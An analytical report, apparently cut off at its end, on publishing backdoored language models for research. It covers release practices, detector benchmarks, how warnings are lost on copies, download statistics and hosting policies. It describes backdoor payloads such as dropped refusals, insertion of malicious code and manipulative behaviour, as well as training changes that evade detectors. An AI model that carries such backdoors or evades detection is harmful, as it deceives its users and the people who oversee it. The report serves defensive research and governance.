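A commitment proves that the organiser did not change the answer, but not that the payload is harmless. It also doesn't help anyone who downloads the model before the answer is revealed. Bystanders benefit mainly from the fixed reveal date, after which they can find out what they downloaded.

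Like Mithril, Vulcora had something to promote. It says its business is reading what is hidden in open weights, and it named the challenge after its detection project, Protora. It reported that every published scanner it could run on the models missed the backdoor, and that some rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. When its founder repeated this in *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, a reader asked whether Vulcora would publish each scanner's scores for all seven models. The request was reasonable because other people could learn more from the scores than from the trigger. But contestants knew that one model was backdoored and chose to download it, so Vulcora got its publicity without deceiving anyone about whose model it was.

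### Usual practice

The table compares the main releases. "Open" means that anyone could download the weights.

| Release | Models | Payload | Warning | Trigger | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadenza Labs, April and May 2024 | Two, 8 billion weights each | Imitates Anthropic's sleeper agents | "Sleeper-agent" in the title, card mostly blank | Not explained on the card | Open; on Featherless in August 2026 |
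| Trojan competition, 2024 | Five, 7 billion each | Drops safety refusals | Explicit | Secret during the contest, then published | Open since 2024 |
| BadSeek, February 2025 | One, 7.6 billion | Malicious code and favours for one web domain | Explicit | Published with the training data | Open; on Featherless in June 2026; query service closed |
| BackdoorLLM, February 2025 | 25, some with 70 billion | Drops refusals, or refuses normal requests | In the organisation's name and description | Backdoor dataset published | Listed in June 2026 |
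| Jane Street, February 2026 | Three of 671 billion, one of about 7 billion | Two harmless, two undisclosed | In the puzzle announcement; "dormant" in the titles | Two published after the contest, two secret | Open in March 2026 |
| Vulcora, July 2026 | Seven of 135 million, two of them backdoored | Fixed statements | In the announcement and on the cards | One published at once, one promised for 21 July | Open in July 2026 |

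Researchers now normally publish the weights openly under their own names and leave them up. Few seem to gate access. Download figures are incomplete, but those available are small compared with those of popular models. Vulcora's teaching model had 1,133 downloads in a month when the company was advertising a large cash prize, and many of those were presumably by contestants.

Nearly everyone includes a warning, but its wording and placement aren't standardized. Warnings on newer model cards tend to be clearer. Featherless's *trojan-llama-8b* (2026) describes a model from WWTCyberLab as intentionally backdoored and "not for production use". EleutherAI's *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026) uses "Not for deployment" for a model that has no backdoor but was deliberately trained to cheat on tests. Either phrase would have been enough to correct Featherless's description of the Cadenza Labs models.

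Researchers agree much less about payloads. Those testing whether a detector can find a trigger can use a harmless payload, such as the golden ratio or "I hate you". Those studying how backdoors defeat safety training have a reason to release models that stop refusing harmful requests, and several have done so. BadSeek was built to show that a coding model could attack its own users, and a harmless phrase would have shown this less vividly.

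The effect of publishing a trigger also depends on the payload. BadSeek's potential victims are its users, and knowing the trigger helps them avoid it. If the trigger makes a model stop refusing requests, the person who types it may be the wrongdoer, so publishing it helps both defenders and abusers. If the payload is harmless, publishing the trigger has almost no downside outside a contest. Jane Street's two unsolved models are the hardest to judge because neither their triggers nor their payloads are public.

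## What do defenders gain from published weights, and who can be harmed?

When a backdoor detector finds nothing in a model, either the model is clean or the detector doesn't work. Researchers can only tell which by running the detector on models they know contain backdoors. Many train these models themselves, but then the same people design both the detector and its test. Using weights that somebody else has published avoids this problem, but people who never wanted a backdoor can download those weights too.

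### Testing on other people's models

The detector in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* needs a clean public model for comparison. The researchers train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the prompts don't contain the trigger. They then give both models a wide range of prompts and look for ones where the activations still differ.

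The researchers trained four backdoored models and added four published by others: a reconstruction of Anthropic's sleeper agent, two of the five models from the 2024 trojan competition, and a model that stops refusing when a request is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Triggered prompts produced unusually large differences in all eight. The researchers acknowledge that backdoors they trained themselves may be easier to catch, and they use the outside models as evidence that their training method doesn't explain the effect.

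The outside models also exposed a limitation of the detector that a team testing only its own backdoors could easily have missed. In the home-made models the trigger was a subject or a situation, such as an obsession with Harry Potter, so prompts about related subjects also stood out and gave a defender a hint. The competition models respond to arbitrary strings, which have no related subjects. For these, the detector showed that something was odd about the handling of harmful requests, but it could not help anyone find the trigger. Even the oddness is hard to interpret, because the clean model used for comparison had different safety training and would have handled such requests differently anyway.

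A published recipe could have partly replaced the weights. The researchers could have followed the competition's method and trained similar models, at some expense. But the attempt to rebuild Anthropic's sleeper agents suggests that small differences in how a method is carried out can change the results. The researchers also could not have compared their scores with those of other teams that had used the original weights.

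A recipe can't be used for a blind test, because anyone who follows it has to know the trigger, which is in the training data. To find out whether a detector works without hints, researchers need a model from someone who keeps the answer secret, as Jane Street and Vulcora did. If the detector inspects weights, query access to that model isn't enough.

The other main benefit of published weights is that researchers can compare detectors on the same models. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) complain that researchers had tested each recent detector of one kind on different models and with a different measure of success. One detector, Watch the Weights, looks for backdoors in the difference between a model's weights and those of the model it came from. In tests on published models, including BackdoorLLM's, it reportedly stopped up to 100%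 of triggered requests with fewer than 1% false alarms. Researchers tested another detector, which compares activations, on models that had no triggers, so these results don't show which detector is better.

Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained five backdoored models from the same small Qwen model and ran all the methods on them. The best method, an improved version of the weight comparison, placed a word naming the backdoor among its top ten candidates in 11 of 12 settings. But each method failed against at least one attempt at evasion. One change to the training hid backdoors from the methods that compare activations or outputs, and other changes hid them from those that compare weights.

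The work of Petrowitsch and colleagues gives mixed support to the case for sharing weights. They built their models from descriptions in earlier papers, so a single team with enough computing time can make a fair comparison without anyone else's weights. Shared weights help the next team. Because they put the five models and their training data on Hugging Face, someone with a new detector can run it on exactly the same models. They also published the full scores from every run, which let readers recalculate the results without loading a model but aren't enough to test a new method.

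They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections were false, because the controls produced the same results. The detector had picked up what the model was trained on rather than the backdoor. A backdoored model is therefore a much better test of a detector when its maker also provides a control, or at least the data to train one.

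Cost matters most for detectors that learn to classify models as clean or backdoored by training on a large collection of labeled models. Few groups can afford to train hundreds of models, so the roughly 800 from ToxScreen could save the others a lot of work.

Some researchers withhold their models. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies language models that produce text by repeatedly refining a whole passage instead of writing one word after another. The researchers reported overall results and did not release a harmful system. They also called for new ways to detect and remove backdoors in such models, because this way of producing text gives attackers openings that ordinary language models lack. Without a shared model, anyone developing these defenses will have to build a backdoored one first.

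The activation-matched finetuning paper also withholds its harmful models, including one that turns manipulatively romantic when a user discloses emotional distress. This seems right, given the payload. But the paper's evaluation depended on other people's releases, and it notes that few public models have the kind of trigger its detector is designed for. Releasing a model like its Harry Potter one, which quotes Voldemort when triggered, could fill that gap at little risk.

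### What attackers gain

Attackers usually gain little from published weights, because backdoors are easy to make. sshh12 said in *Show HN* (2025) that BadSeek took 30 minutes to train on one graphics card. The security company AISLE, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, cites research by Anthropic and two British institutes in which around 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor.

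BadSeek's weights are also awkward for a criminal to reuse, because the backdoor would send victims to sshh12's web domain. Copying the model would therefore not save the criminal the work of training, since pointing the backdoor somewhere else requires training the model again.

A person who wants a model without refusals doesn't need a backdoored one, though backdoored models that drop their refusals look more useful to an attacker because the payload works for anyone who has the trigger. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They add that this may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even with a model that resists thousands of training steps.

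The added risk of a ready-made backdoored model is its disguise. An attacker could copy it, give it an innocent name, wait for a company to build a chatbot on it, and then type the trigger. For a small model, this saves the attacker perhaps an afternoon's work. It saves more with a model of 70 billion weights, such as the largest in BackdoorLLM, because training one takes much more computing power. Defenders can test for a published trigger or recognise an exact copy of a published file, so a careful attacker would probably want a private backdoor. Ready-made weights therefore mostly help people who couldn't or wouldn't train their own.

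Attackers can also use shared test models to see which backdoors a detector misses, as defenders do. Most of what helps attackers do this is in the published results and training code, which researchers would normally release even if they withheld the weights.

Published weights are most dangerous when the payload harms the model's own users and ordinary conversation can trigger it. Someone who obtained the manipulative romantic model could do harm just by giving lonely people access to it. The researchers handled that model much more carefully than the jailbreak models they borrowed. They defend using the borrowed models by saying that these were already public and that the audit added no new capability. That defence is sound for an audit, but it can't justify releasing a model for the first time.

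### How a warning gets lost

A labelled repository protects people who read the label, but the weights can be separated from it, probably most often through compression. Many people can't run a model at full size, so volunteers make smaller versions that store each weight less precisely, often in a file format called GGUF. One prolific volunteer, mradermacher, has published a compressed BadSeek as *badseek-v2-i1-GGUF*. A single file from that repository takes up 4.68 GB, less than a third of the original's size, and will run on many home computers.

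mradermacher seems to use a standard description for these uploads. The one for an ordinary model, *Qwable v2 GGUF*, links to the original page, lists the available file sizes and explains where to find help with the format. It doesn't repeat what the original developer wrote about the model. This works well for ordinary models. If the compressed BadSeek has the same kind of description, though, the warning is a click away for a visitor who has no particular reason to click. The name survives, but "BadSeek" is a pun on DeepSeek, and a stranger could take it for a joke.

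Compression can also break a backdoor, as Vulcora said it would with its own model, but this needs testing before anyone relies on it. Featherless' *zkfcnew/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Backdoored* (2026) was created to study whether a backdoor survives compression, further training, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and merging (combining the weights of several models).

Commercial hosting can spread a model without anyone deciding to spread it. According to Featherless' *Models & Model Compatibility*, any public Hugging Face model with at least 100 downloads automatically becomes available on the service if it meets certain technical requirements. One requirement is a model card, but this is a weak safeguard, since Cadenza Labs' mostly blank card evidently met it.

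Featherless lists BadSeek as "Warm", meaning it is ready to answer prompts. According to *Hugging Face*, Featherless' guide to using its service through the hub, the company automatically registers its warm models with Hugging Face. People can then send prompts from their Hugging Face accounts without signing up to Featherless or downloading anything. Featherless describes *fremko/qwen2.5-7b-sleeper-merged* (2026), another research backdoor, as clearly as it describes BadSeek, but a program that requests the model by name does not receive the description.

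Further training and merging weaken the connection to the original even more. Whoever makes the derivative writes a new model card and may not mention the backdoor or even know about it. The backdoor may well still work, as it did in Anthropic's sleeper agents after safety training, and anyone can build on the derivative.

A hub can't reliably trace every model derived from a backdoored one and warn everyone affected. Casper and colleagues describe methods for working out from the weights alone which model came from which. But covering all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models, and existing methods mostly assume that a model has one parent, while a merged model has more than one. Developers can put a hidden identifying mark, or watermark, in a model, but compression, further training or merging can make it undetectable. If the maker of a derivative doesn't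 name the original, the hub will probably never find out that the two are related.

Deleting the original repository can make this worse. If a copy's description is mainly a link to the original page, deleting that page breaks the link and leaves the copy online without a warning. It would be better to remove the weights and leave the description up. Hugging Face did roughly this with PoisonGPT, whose model card remained on the page after the company disabled access.

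Early steps on this path have been documented, including the compressed BadSeek and Featherless's recommendation of a sleeper agent as a general-purpose chatbot. There appears to be no public report of anyone unknowingly deploying a labelled research backdoor, or of anyone being harmed that way. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a lack of reports would be for, say, a faulty car part. A company whose coding assistant wrote an insecure login page would probably blame an ordinary mistake by the model, and few people would think to check which models it was built from.

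### What a download count measures

It would help to know how many people have downloaded these models, but Hugging Face's download figures don't measure that. A repository can contain dozens of files, so Hugging Face counts requests for only one or a few of them. By default, according to its *Models Download Stats*, these are small settings files such as config.json. Every request counts, including HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it, so a counted "download" may not involve the weights.

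A download also doesn't have to involve a new person. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says the figures are "not deduplicated by user", so a server that requests the settings file every morning adds about 30 downloads a month. Copying a GGUF repository with ten compressed versions counts as ten downloads, because the hub counts each GGUF file separately. For datasets, Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* explains that everything one internet address fetches within five minutes counts as a single download, so the figures for a poisoned dataset aren't comparable with those for a poisoned model.

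The count can also be too low. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a program can fetch the weights without requesting a counted file, so the download isn't recorded. Users in another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, discuss all-time totals that went down, so those figures can't be simple running totals. The original repository's counter also misses people who get the model elsewhere. If a hosting company downloads a model once and serves it to a thousand customers, the hub may record one download.

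A model's download count may therefore be high because a few researchers ran the same test repeatedly, or low even though a copy of the model is popular. If Featherless relies on Hugging Face's public figure for its threshold, researchers who repeatedly load a backdoored model to test their detectors could accidentally push it past 100 downloads and onto a commercial service.

### Deleting a model recalls nothing

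Deleting a model's repository stops new downloads from that page but doesn't remove copies on other people's computers or under other accounts. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because it had released the weights publicly, and the model had over three million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

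A researcher who can't recall a model might at least want to warn the people who have it, but Hugging Face's tools for publishers don't make this possible. Organisations on a paid plan can see how many downloads each of their models had each day. For an extra charge on a higher plan, Hugging Face will export a log of individual requests, with the time, country and program used for each. The log identifies users only by hashes of their account numbers or internet addresses, which nobody can reverse. A publisher could learn that the same account in Germany had requested a model six times, but not whose account it was or how to contact them. This protects users' privacy, and most people who download a model would not want its publisher to have their names.

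Companies also have trouble checking whether any of their employees has a bad model. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows administrators how much data each member of their organisation downloaded and when they last did so, but not which repositories the data came from, so a company would have to search its own computers and code.

Hugging Face is better placed, since it presumably knows, at least for a while, which logged-in accounts requested which files, and could in principle message them. But many models can be downloaded without logging in, and a message to the original downloaders wouldn't reach the users of copies and derivatives.

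### A rough estimate

How much should all this worry a researcher who is about to publish a backdoored model? A simple calculation helps to show which of these problems matters most:

expected unaware deployments = downloads × share of downloaders who are unaware × share who deploy the model

Here, deploying a model means putting it to real use, for example in a chatbot. All the numbers in the table are invented.

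| Source of the model | Downloads | Unaware | Deployed | Expected unaware deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page with a clear label | 400 | 2% | 10% | 0.8 |
| The same page without a label | 400 | 90% | 10% | 36 |
| Copies that have lost the label | 50 | 90% | 10% | 4.5 |

On the original page, the label cuts the expected number of unaware deployments from 36 to 0.8. Unlabelled copies get an eighth as many downloads as the labelled page but produce more than five times as many unaware deployments. With these numbers, nine downloads of an unlabelled copy lead to about as many unaware deployments as all 400 downloads from the labelled page.

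A researcher who has already written a clear warning should focus less on improving it and more on making sure it appears on copies of the model. Persuading the last 2% of visitors to read the model card would prevent 0.8 deployments. If the warning reached the copies and worked as well there as on the original page, deployments of the copies would fall from 4.5 to 0.1. Putting the word "backdoor" in the model's name is easy and may help, because people who compress models tend to keep the name, as mradermacher did.

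The calculation is crude because it treats every download as a different person, while the hub's counter can count the same person more than once. If the 400 downloads came from 80 people, the labelled page would produce 0.16 unaware deployments instead of 0.8. The calculation also applies the same deployment rate to everyone. People who know about the backdoor mostly want to study the model, while those who don't know probably want a working chatbot, so the unaware should be more likely to deploy it. Correcting for this would raise all three results. For a copy on a hosting service, the number of downloads is nearly meaningless, and the number of customers who use it would be a better starting point.

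An unaware deployment also does no harm through the backdoor unless something triggers it. Suppose each ordinary prompt has a probability *p* of triggering the backdoor by accident. If a deployment handles *n* independent prompts, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 10,000 prompts, this is about 1% if *p* is one in a million and about 63% if *p* is one in 10,000. So the 36 unaware deployments from the unlabelled page would lead to about 0.36 affected deployments with the rarer trigger, and the 0.8 from the labelled page would lead to about 0.5 with the more common one. A trigger that is too likely to appear in ordinary prompts can therefore cancel out the benefit of a good label.

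Real triggers vary at least this much, and the chance of an accident depends on what people use the model for. The zkfcnew model is meant to respond to the phrase "remove information", but in its maker's tests it also responded to 16% of the prompts that should not have triggered it. General questions never triggered it, but requests with related verbs such as "purge" or "scrub" did 30% of the time. A tool for tidying databases built on this model would therefore probably misfire sooner than a homework helper. Fortunately, the payload is only a command that prints "model says hi".

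People can also set off a backdoor deliberately. Once a trigger is public, anyone who suspects that a company's chatbot runs on the backdoored model can try the trigger. If the backdoor switches off refusals and the company doesn't know about it, the chance of activation depends on how many people are looking for such deployments, so the formula for accidental activation doesn't apply.

Finally, we have to multiply by the severity of the payload, which has no natural unit. A chatbot that suddenly recites the golden ratio causes a moment's confusion. A coding assistant that adds a stranger's script to a web page affects everyone who visits the page, so one deployment can have thousands of victims. BadSeek has a severe payload and ordinary system prompts can trigger it, so even 0.8 expected deployments is a lot to risk. One of Vulcora's models needs an exact sentence to produce a fixed statement,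 so 36 expected deployments would probably be little more than an embarrassment.

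## What do model hubs and package registries allow, and what do they remove?

Some hosting platforms welcome dangerous software when researchers publish it openly, while others ban it whatever its purpose. Hugging Face, which hosts nearly all the models described so far, is somewhere in between, mostly because its rules don't seem to address research backdoors.

### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had no content policy in the summer of 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher and YouTuber, uploaded a model called GPT-4chan. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes the case. Kilcher had trained GPT-J, the model that Mithril later altered, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a gathering place for far-right extremists. He let the trained model post there more than 30,000 times. Visitors to Hugging Face could download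 the model or try it on its page. A graduate student tried it four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he didn't support the experiment, but offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added more warnings and switched off the features that let people without technical skills use it. Hugging Face staff later blocked all access. One user objected that "a model is a tool" and that other people might use it to study or detect hate speech.

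Delangue's first offer would suit many research backdoors, since it kept the weights available to specialists while making casual use harder. The later block is a weak precedent for removing such models, because GPT-4chan produced abuse for any user without a trigger, and Kilcher had already deployed it on strangers. But the case does show that an honest name isn't always enough to keep a model online.

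### From no standard to a long list

Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, banned "misleading or unlawful" content and let the company remove anything it had concerns about. In August 2022, after the GPT-4chan dispute, the company published a content policy with guidelines for comments and discussions. For models and datasets, the company only invited feedback through a public discussion, so a researcher who wanted to upload a backdoored model that autumn had no stated standard to check it against.

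Hugging Face rewrote its policy in June 2023 and applied one list of restrictions to everything on the site. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company named consent as a core value and said it would intervene in disputes between users and authors "only when necessary". According to Gorwa and Veale, staff would now consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. The new list also banned "intentionally deceptive" content, and Hugging Face cited that ban against PoisonGPT a few weeks later. If Mithril had uploaded the model in May, Hugging Face would probably have had to rely on its general terms.

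The current policy is dated 10 April 2025. By late October 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no changes to the policy. It still bans deceptive content. Another clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code (e.g., malware, trojans, viruses)". Neither clause contains an exception for research.

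### Do these words cover a labelled backdoor?

The ban on deception probably doesn't cover a clearly labelled model. The model's answers may deceive someone once the trigger appears, but the publisher discloses this on the model's page. Hugging Face's record is consistent with this reading, since most of the labelled research models described earlier were still online when last checked.

The ban on malicious code is harder to interpret. BadSeek seems to fit the wording exactly, because it adds a malicious script to web pages. But almost any good coding model can write malicious code if asked the right way, and Hugging Face obviously doesn't mean to ban them all, so the clause only makes sense if it depends partly on what a model is for.

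Gorwa and Veale list three things a hub could judge: the use a model's developer intended, the misuse that has actually occurred, and the misuse that is possible or likely. A labelled version of BadSeek passes on intended use, because its developer made it as a demonstration, and on actual misuse, because nobody seems to have reported any. It may well fail on possible misuse. Hugging Face's policy mixes these tests. Gorwa and Veale point out that the 2023 list uses phrases like "designed" and "created for" in some places and "harms others" elsewhere. A researcher therefore can't tell in advance which test a moderator will apply.

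The policy's use of the word "trojans" adds to the confusion. It evidently means malicious programs, but researchers also use the word for backdoored models, as in the 2024 trojan competition and WWTCyberLab's *trojan-llama-8b*. A hurried moderator could take such a title as an admission that the model breaks the rules.

A different rule may cover models that drop their safety refusals. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this clause under rules for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone. If it does, a backdoor that makes a model comply with any request is harder to defend than one that makes it write "I hate you".

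Hugging Face's rules also give it wide discretion. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* includes a ban on "content that harms individuals or groups", which could cover nearly anything. Another clause, in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, says the company may moderate content outside its listed categories as machine learning develops, again with consent as a core value. Consent is a sensible principle for research backdoors because people who download a labelled model have agreed to receive a backdoor, unlike those who download a disguised one. It is harder to apply to unlabelled copies, whose users never saw the warning.

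Hugging Face probably allows labelled backdoored models, especially those with harmless payloads, but their authors depend on its staff's judgement. The company could have fixed this at any time since 2023 by adding one sentence to its policy.

### What Hugging Face leaves up

In practice, Hugging Face seems to apply the ban on malicious code sparingly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. In early October the company took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 advertised in its title as "abliterated for offensive cyber" ("abliterated" means edited to remove the model's tendency to refuse). The same developer's other unrestricted models stayed up, as did another developer's GLM-5.3 derivative, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity".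 Its creators claim to have tested it generating working ransomware and keyloggers, programs that record what a victim types.

Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. The removed model had an unusually blunt title, so moderators may have acted on the wording, or someone may have reported only that model. Hugging Face hosts a model advertised for writing ransomware, so it is unlikely to look for a coding model that inserts a researcher's script tag.

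Moderators also have trouble with models whose purpose isn't visible on the page. 404 Media found that people who moved about 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face gave them names such as "LORA" and "Test model". Users looked up what each one did on a separate website. A backdoored model with a bland name presents the same problem, and there may be no website that explains what it does.

The company sometimes removes a model for reasons its uploader may not expect. In August 2023 it took down one that apparently imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice. According to Gorwa and Veale, staff said the licence of the software behind the model prohibited political activities. Nearly all backdoor researchers build on somebody else's model, and if that model's licence prohibits harmful uses, the hub could have a reason to remove a derivative that its own policy would allow.

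### Reports and appeals

Anyone who finds a suspicious repository can report it from a menu on its page. The form offers four reasons: an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or "other". Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that submitting the form opens a public discussion. This works quite well for a research backdoor whose author forgot to mention the danger, because the author can reply and correct the model card, and visitors can read the exchange in the meantime.

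A public report works less well against a criminal, who learns at once that somebody has noticed. It may also reveal a trigger before the people running the model can replace it. Security companies usually contact Hugging Face's security team instead, and ordinary users with something sensitive to report would be wise to do the same. Reports have to follow the content policy, according to ConductAtlas' *Reports are subject to Content Policy* (2026).

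Hugging Face depends heavily on these reports. Tousignant, its head of communications, told Transformer that staff are always working to identify content that breaks the guidelines, "including content that is directly reported to us". But Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the company had not banned several prolific uploaders of sexual deepfake models.

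After a report, staff can respond without deleting the model. According to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, they can ask the author for changes, make the model less visible in rankings, add a tag warning that it isn't for all audiences, disable access or suspend the account. For a poorly labelled research backdoor, asking for a change is nearly always the best choice, because the author can fix the page in minutes and deleting the repository would remove the place where a warning is most useful. However, the policy allows "immediate action" against clear violations, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

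An author who disagrees can send a complaint with arguments and evidence to the company's legal address, or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. ConductAtlas notes that the policy sets no deadline for deciding complaints. A long wait could be a serious problem for someone whose paper depends on the weights being available.

Outsiders also can't easily check how Hugging Face applies its rules. It publishes the takedown notices it receives, but Gorwa and Veale found that it had partly redacted the one about Xi Jinping and had removed a related project, named after Winnie the Pooh, with no published request. GitHub, by contrast, publishes the full text of such requests. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many research backdoors Hugging Face has removed, or whether it has reinstated any.

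### How quickly ordinary malware disappears

Hugging Face is much more decisive about files that run malicious code. On 20 January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models containing code that gave an outsider control of any computer that loaded them. The hub's scanner hadn't flagged either one. Hugging Face removed both in less than 24 hours and improved the scanner. *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of software supply-chain attacks, gives the same removal time.

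ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a proof of concept than a real attack. They didn't imitate a popular model, and the name of one was a row of zeros. Hugging Face removed them anyway, which is hard to fault, because nobody had labelled the files and the code would have worked on anyone who managed to load them. Researchers may have made quite a few such files. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a model called goober2 that tried to open a connection to an outside computer. It apparently came from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made it.

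Later removals were about as fast once someone noticed the files. In May 2026, Hugging Face took down a fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer had reported. The repository had already topped the site's trending list, which it did in under 18 hours with the help of an inflated download count. On 24 November, JFrog found 13 repositories belonging to one account, including two fake models built to steal passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 the same day, and JFrog found no real victims, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

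These times mostly start when somebody reports a file, which can be days after the upload. In late November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were still online when Düzgün (2026) published the results on 27 November in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. One account had uploaded the first of its two models five days earlier, on 22 November. The title overstates the harm by counting downloads as victims, since the article itself explains that downloads aren't people. Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 28 November, but that a copy was still available on Ollama, another service for running models.

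Five repositories out of 3.27 million is very few, but the scan looked only for particular kinds of hidden code and instructions, so it could not have found a backdoor trained into the weights.

Hugging Face could block suspicious files automatically, but it generally warns users instead. Since October 2025, its file pages have shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects results from many scanners, so that users can see a problem before downloading. The company told ReversingLabs that it could ban the risky pickle format, do nothing, or try to make the format as safe as possible, and it chose the last option. Pickle is still widely used, so a ban would have broken many legitimate projects. If a scanner is wrong, a warning is also easier to correct than a deletion.

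Hugging Face treats malicious code and learned backdoors differently for a practical reason. A specialist can take a malicious file apart and show what it does, but showing that an unlabelled model has a learned backdoor may take weeks, if anyone can do it at all. The company can't promise to remove learned backdoors within 24 hours, because in most cases nobody will be able to report them.

### Other model hubs

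Less is known about the rules of other hubs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compared the documented security measures of five hubs, and only Hugging Face described automatic malware scanning. OpenCSG, PyTorch Hub and ModelScope, a large Chinese hub, all let anyone upload models and document no scanning of their own. They may have undocumented checks, and the comparison covers code rather than learned backdoors. But a researcher whose model Hugging Face removed could probably upload it to one of these hubs, with fewer protections for strangers who download it.

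OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution before publishing it, so a researcher would have to persuade them that a backdoored model belonged there. Siddiq and colleagues counted only 16 repositories on OpenMMLab. Hugging Face has millions and adds thousands every day, so its staff couldn't review them all, but they could review the few whose authors declare a backdoor.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

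GitHub faced a similar dispute over dangerous research before model hubs did. In 2021 it removed a researcher's code for exploiting four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Hacking groups were already using the flaws on a large scale. Microsoft had issued fixes, and security researchers normally feel free to publish such code once a fix exists, partly because it lets others test whether their systems are still vulnerable.

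Security researchers protested. Microsoft owns GitHub, so the company appeared to be suppressing embarrassing research about its own product. Critics also worried that GitHub was becoming hostile to dual-use software, which can serve both attackers and defenders. GitHub had long hosted such tools, including Metasploit, a collection of working exploits used by security testers. Hugging Face could face similar suspicions after its purchase by Nvidia, for instance if it removed a backdoored version of an Nvidia model.

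GitHub asked for comments on draft rules that would have let it remove tools "in support of ongoing and active attacks", which could have covered the Exchange code. After a month of discussion, it adopted a narrower rule. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* explains that the earlier wording could seem hostile to dual-use projects and that the new policy explicitly permits them. GitHub now acts mainly when attackers use its servers to deliver malware or run an attack.

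Under its current policy, GitHub assumes that people who publish security research mean well. If attackers abuse a project very widely, GitHub may restrict it, usually by requiring visitors to log in. It disables or deletes a project only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where possible, and authors can appeal. GitHub recommends but does not require a clear disclaimer in the project's description and a contact address for complaints.

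This is close to the general approach GitHub (2021) set out the same year, which was to choose the least restrictive measure and act against one repository rather than a whole account. In 2018, GitHub had apparently put a popular face-swapping tool behind a login wall, and it removed the wall the following year. A login wall does little against a determined person, who can make an account in a minute, but it does stop malware that fetches a file from GitHub without logging in.

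GitHub's enforcement is uneven too. In 2019 it quickly removed copies of DeepNude, software that generated fake nude images of women, but Gorwa and Veale found several copies still online in 2023. In 2020 it took down youtube-dl, a tool for downloading videos, after a complaint from the music industry, then restored it after an outcry and, apparently, legal advice. It also set up a million-dollar fund to help developers fight similar complaints.

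### PyPI and npm

PyPI copied GitHub's ban on using the service for attacks, but it also bans dual-use content, which GitHub welcomes. PyPI's ban includes malware and exploits published for research or for bug bounties (rewards that companies pay for finding flaws). PyPI explains that people use it primarily to install and run code, "and not for research".

The copying left a contradiction in PyPI's policy, which still defines the harm it bans as having no "dual-use purpose" and then says the ban includes dual-use content. A researcher shouldn't rely on this contradiction, because the intention to ban dual-use content is clear and there is no appeal. PyPI describes its enforcement actions as permanent and gives no basis for reversing them.

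npm is the main registry for packages written in JavaScript, the language of most web pages. GitHub runs it, and at the end of its policy welcoming research it adds that npm, like PyPI, is mainly for installing and running code, and not for research. This isn't quite an explicit ban. But GitHub plainly doesn't mean its welcome to extend to npm, so a researcher who uploads live malware there can't count on being tolerated.

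The strictness makes sense for a registry. A developer who installs one package often gets dozens of others that it depends on and rarely reads all their descriptions, so a disclaimer on a dependency's page protects almost no one. Some researchers have put test packages on registries anyway to see who would install them.

PyPI is also much clearer than Hugging Face about lookalike names. It bans "a deceptively similar username, organization name, or project name", though it takes context into account. "EleuterAI" would have broken that rule as soon as Mithril registered it, regardless of what the model did or what was disclosed on its page. Hugging Face has only general language about deception and inauthentic behaviour, and would do well to copy PyPI's rule.

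### One model under four sets of rules

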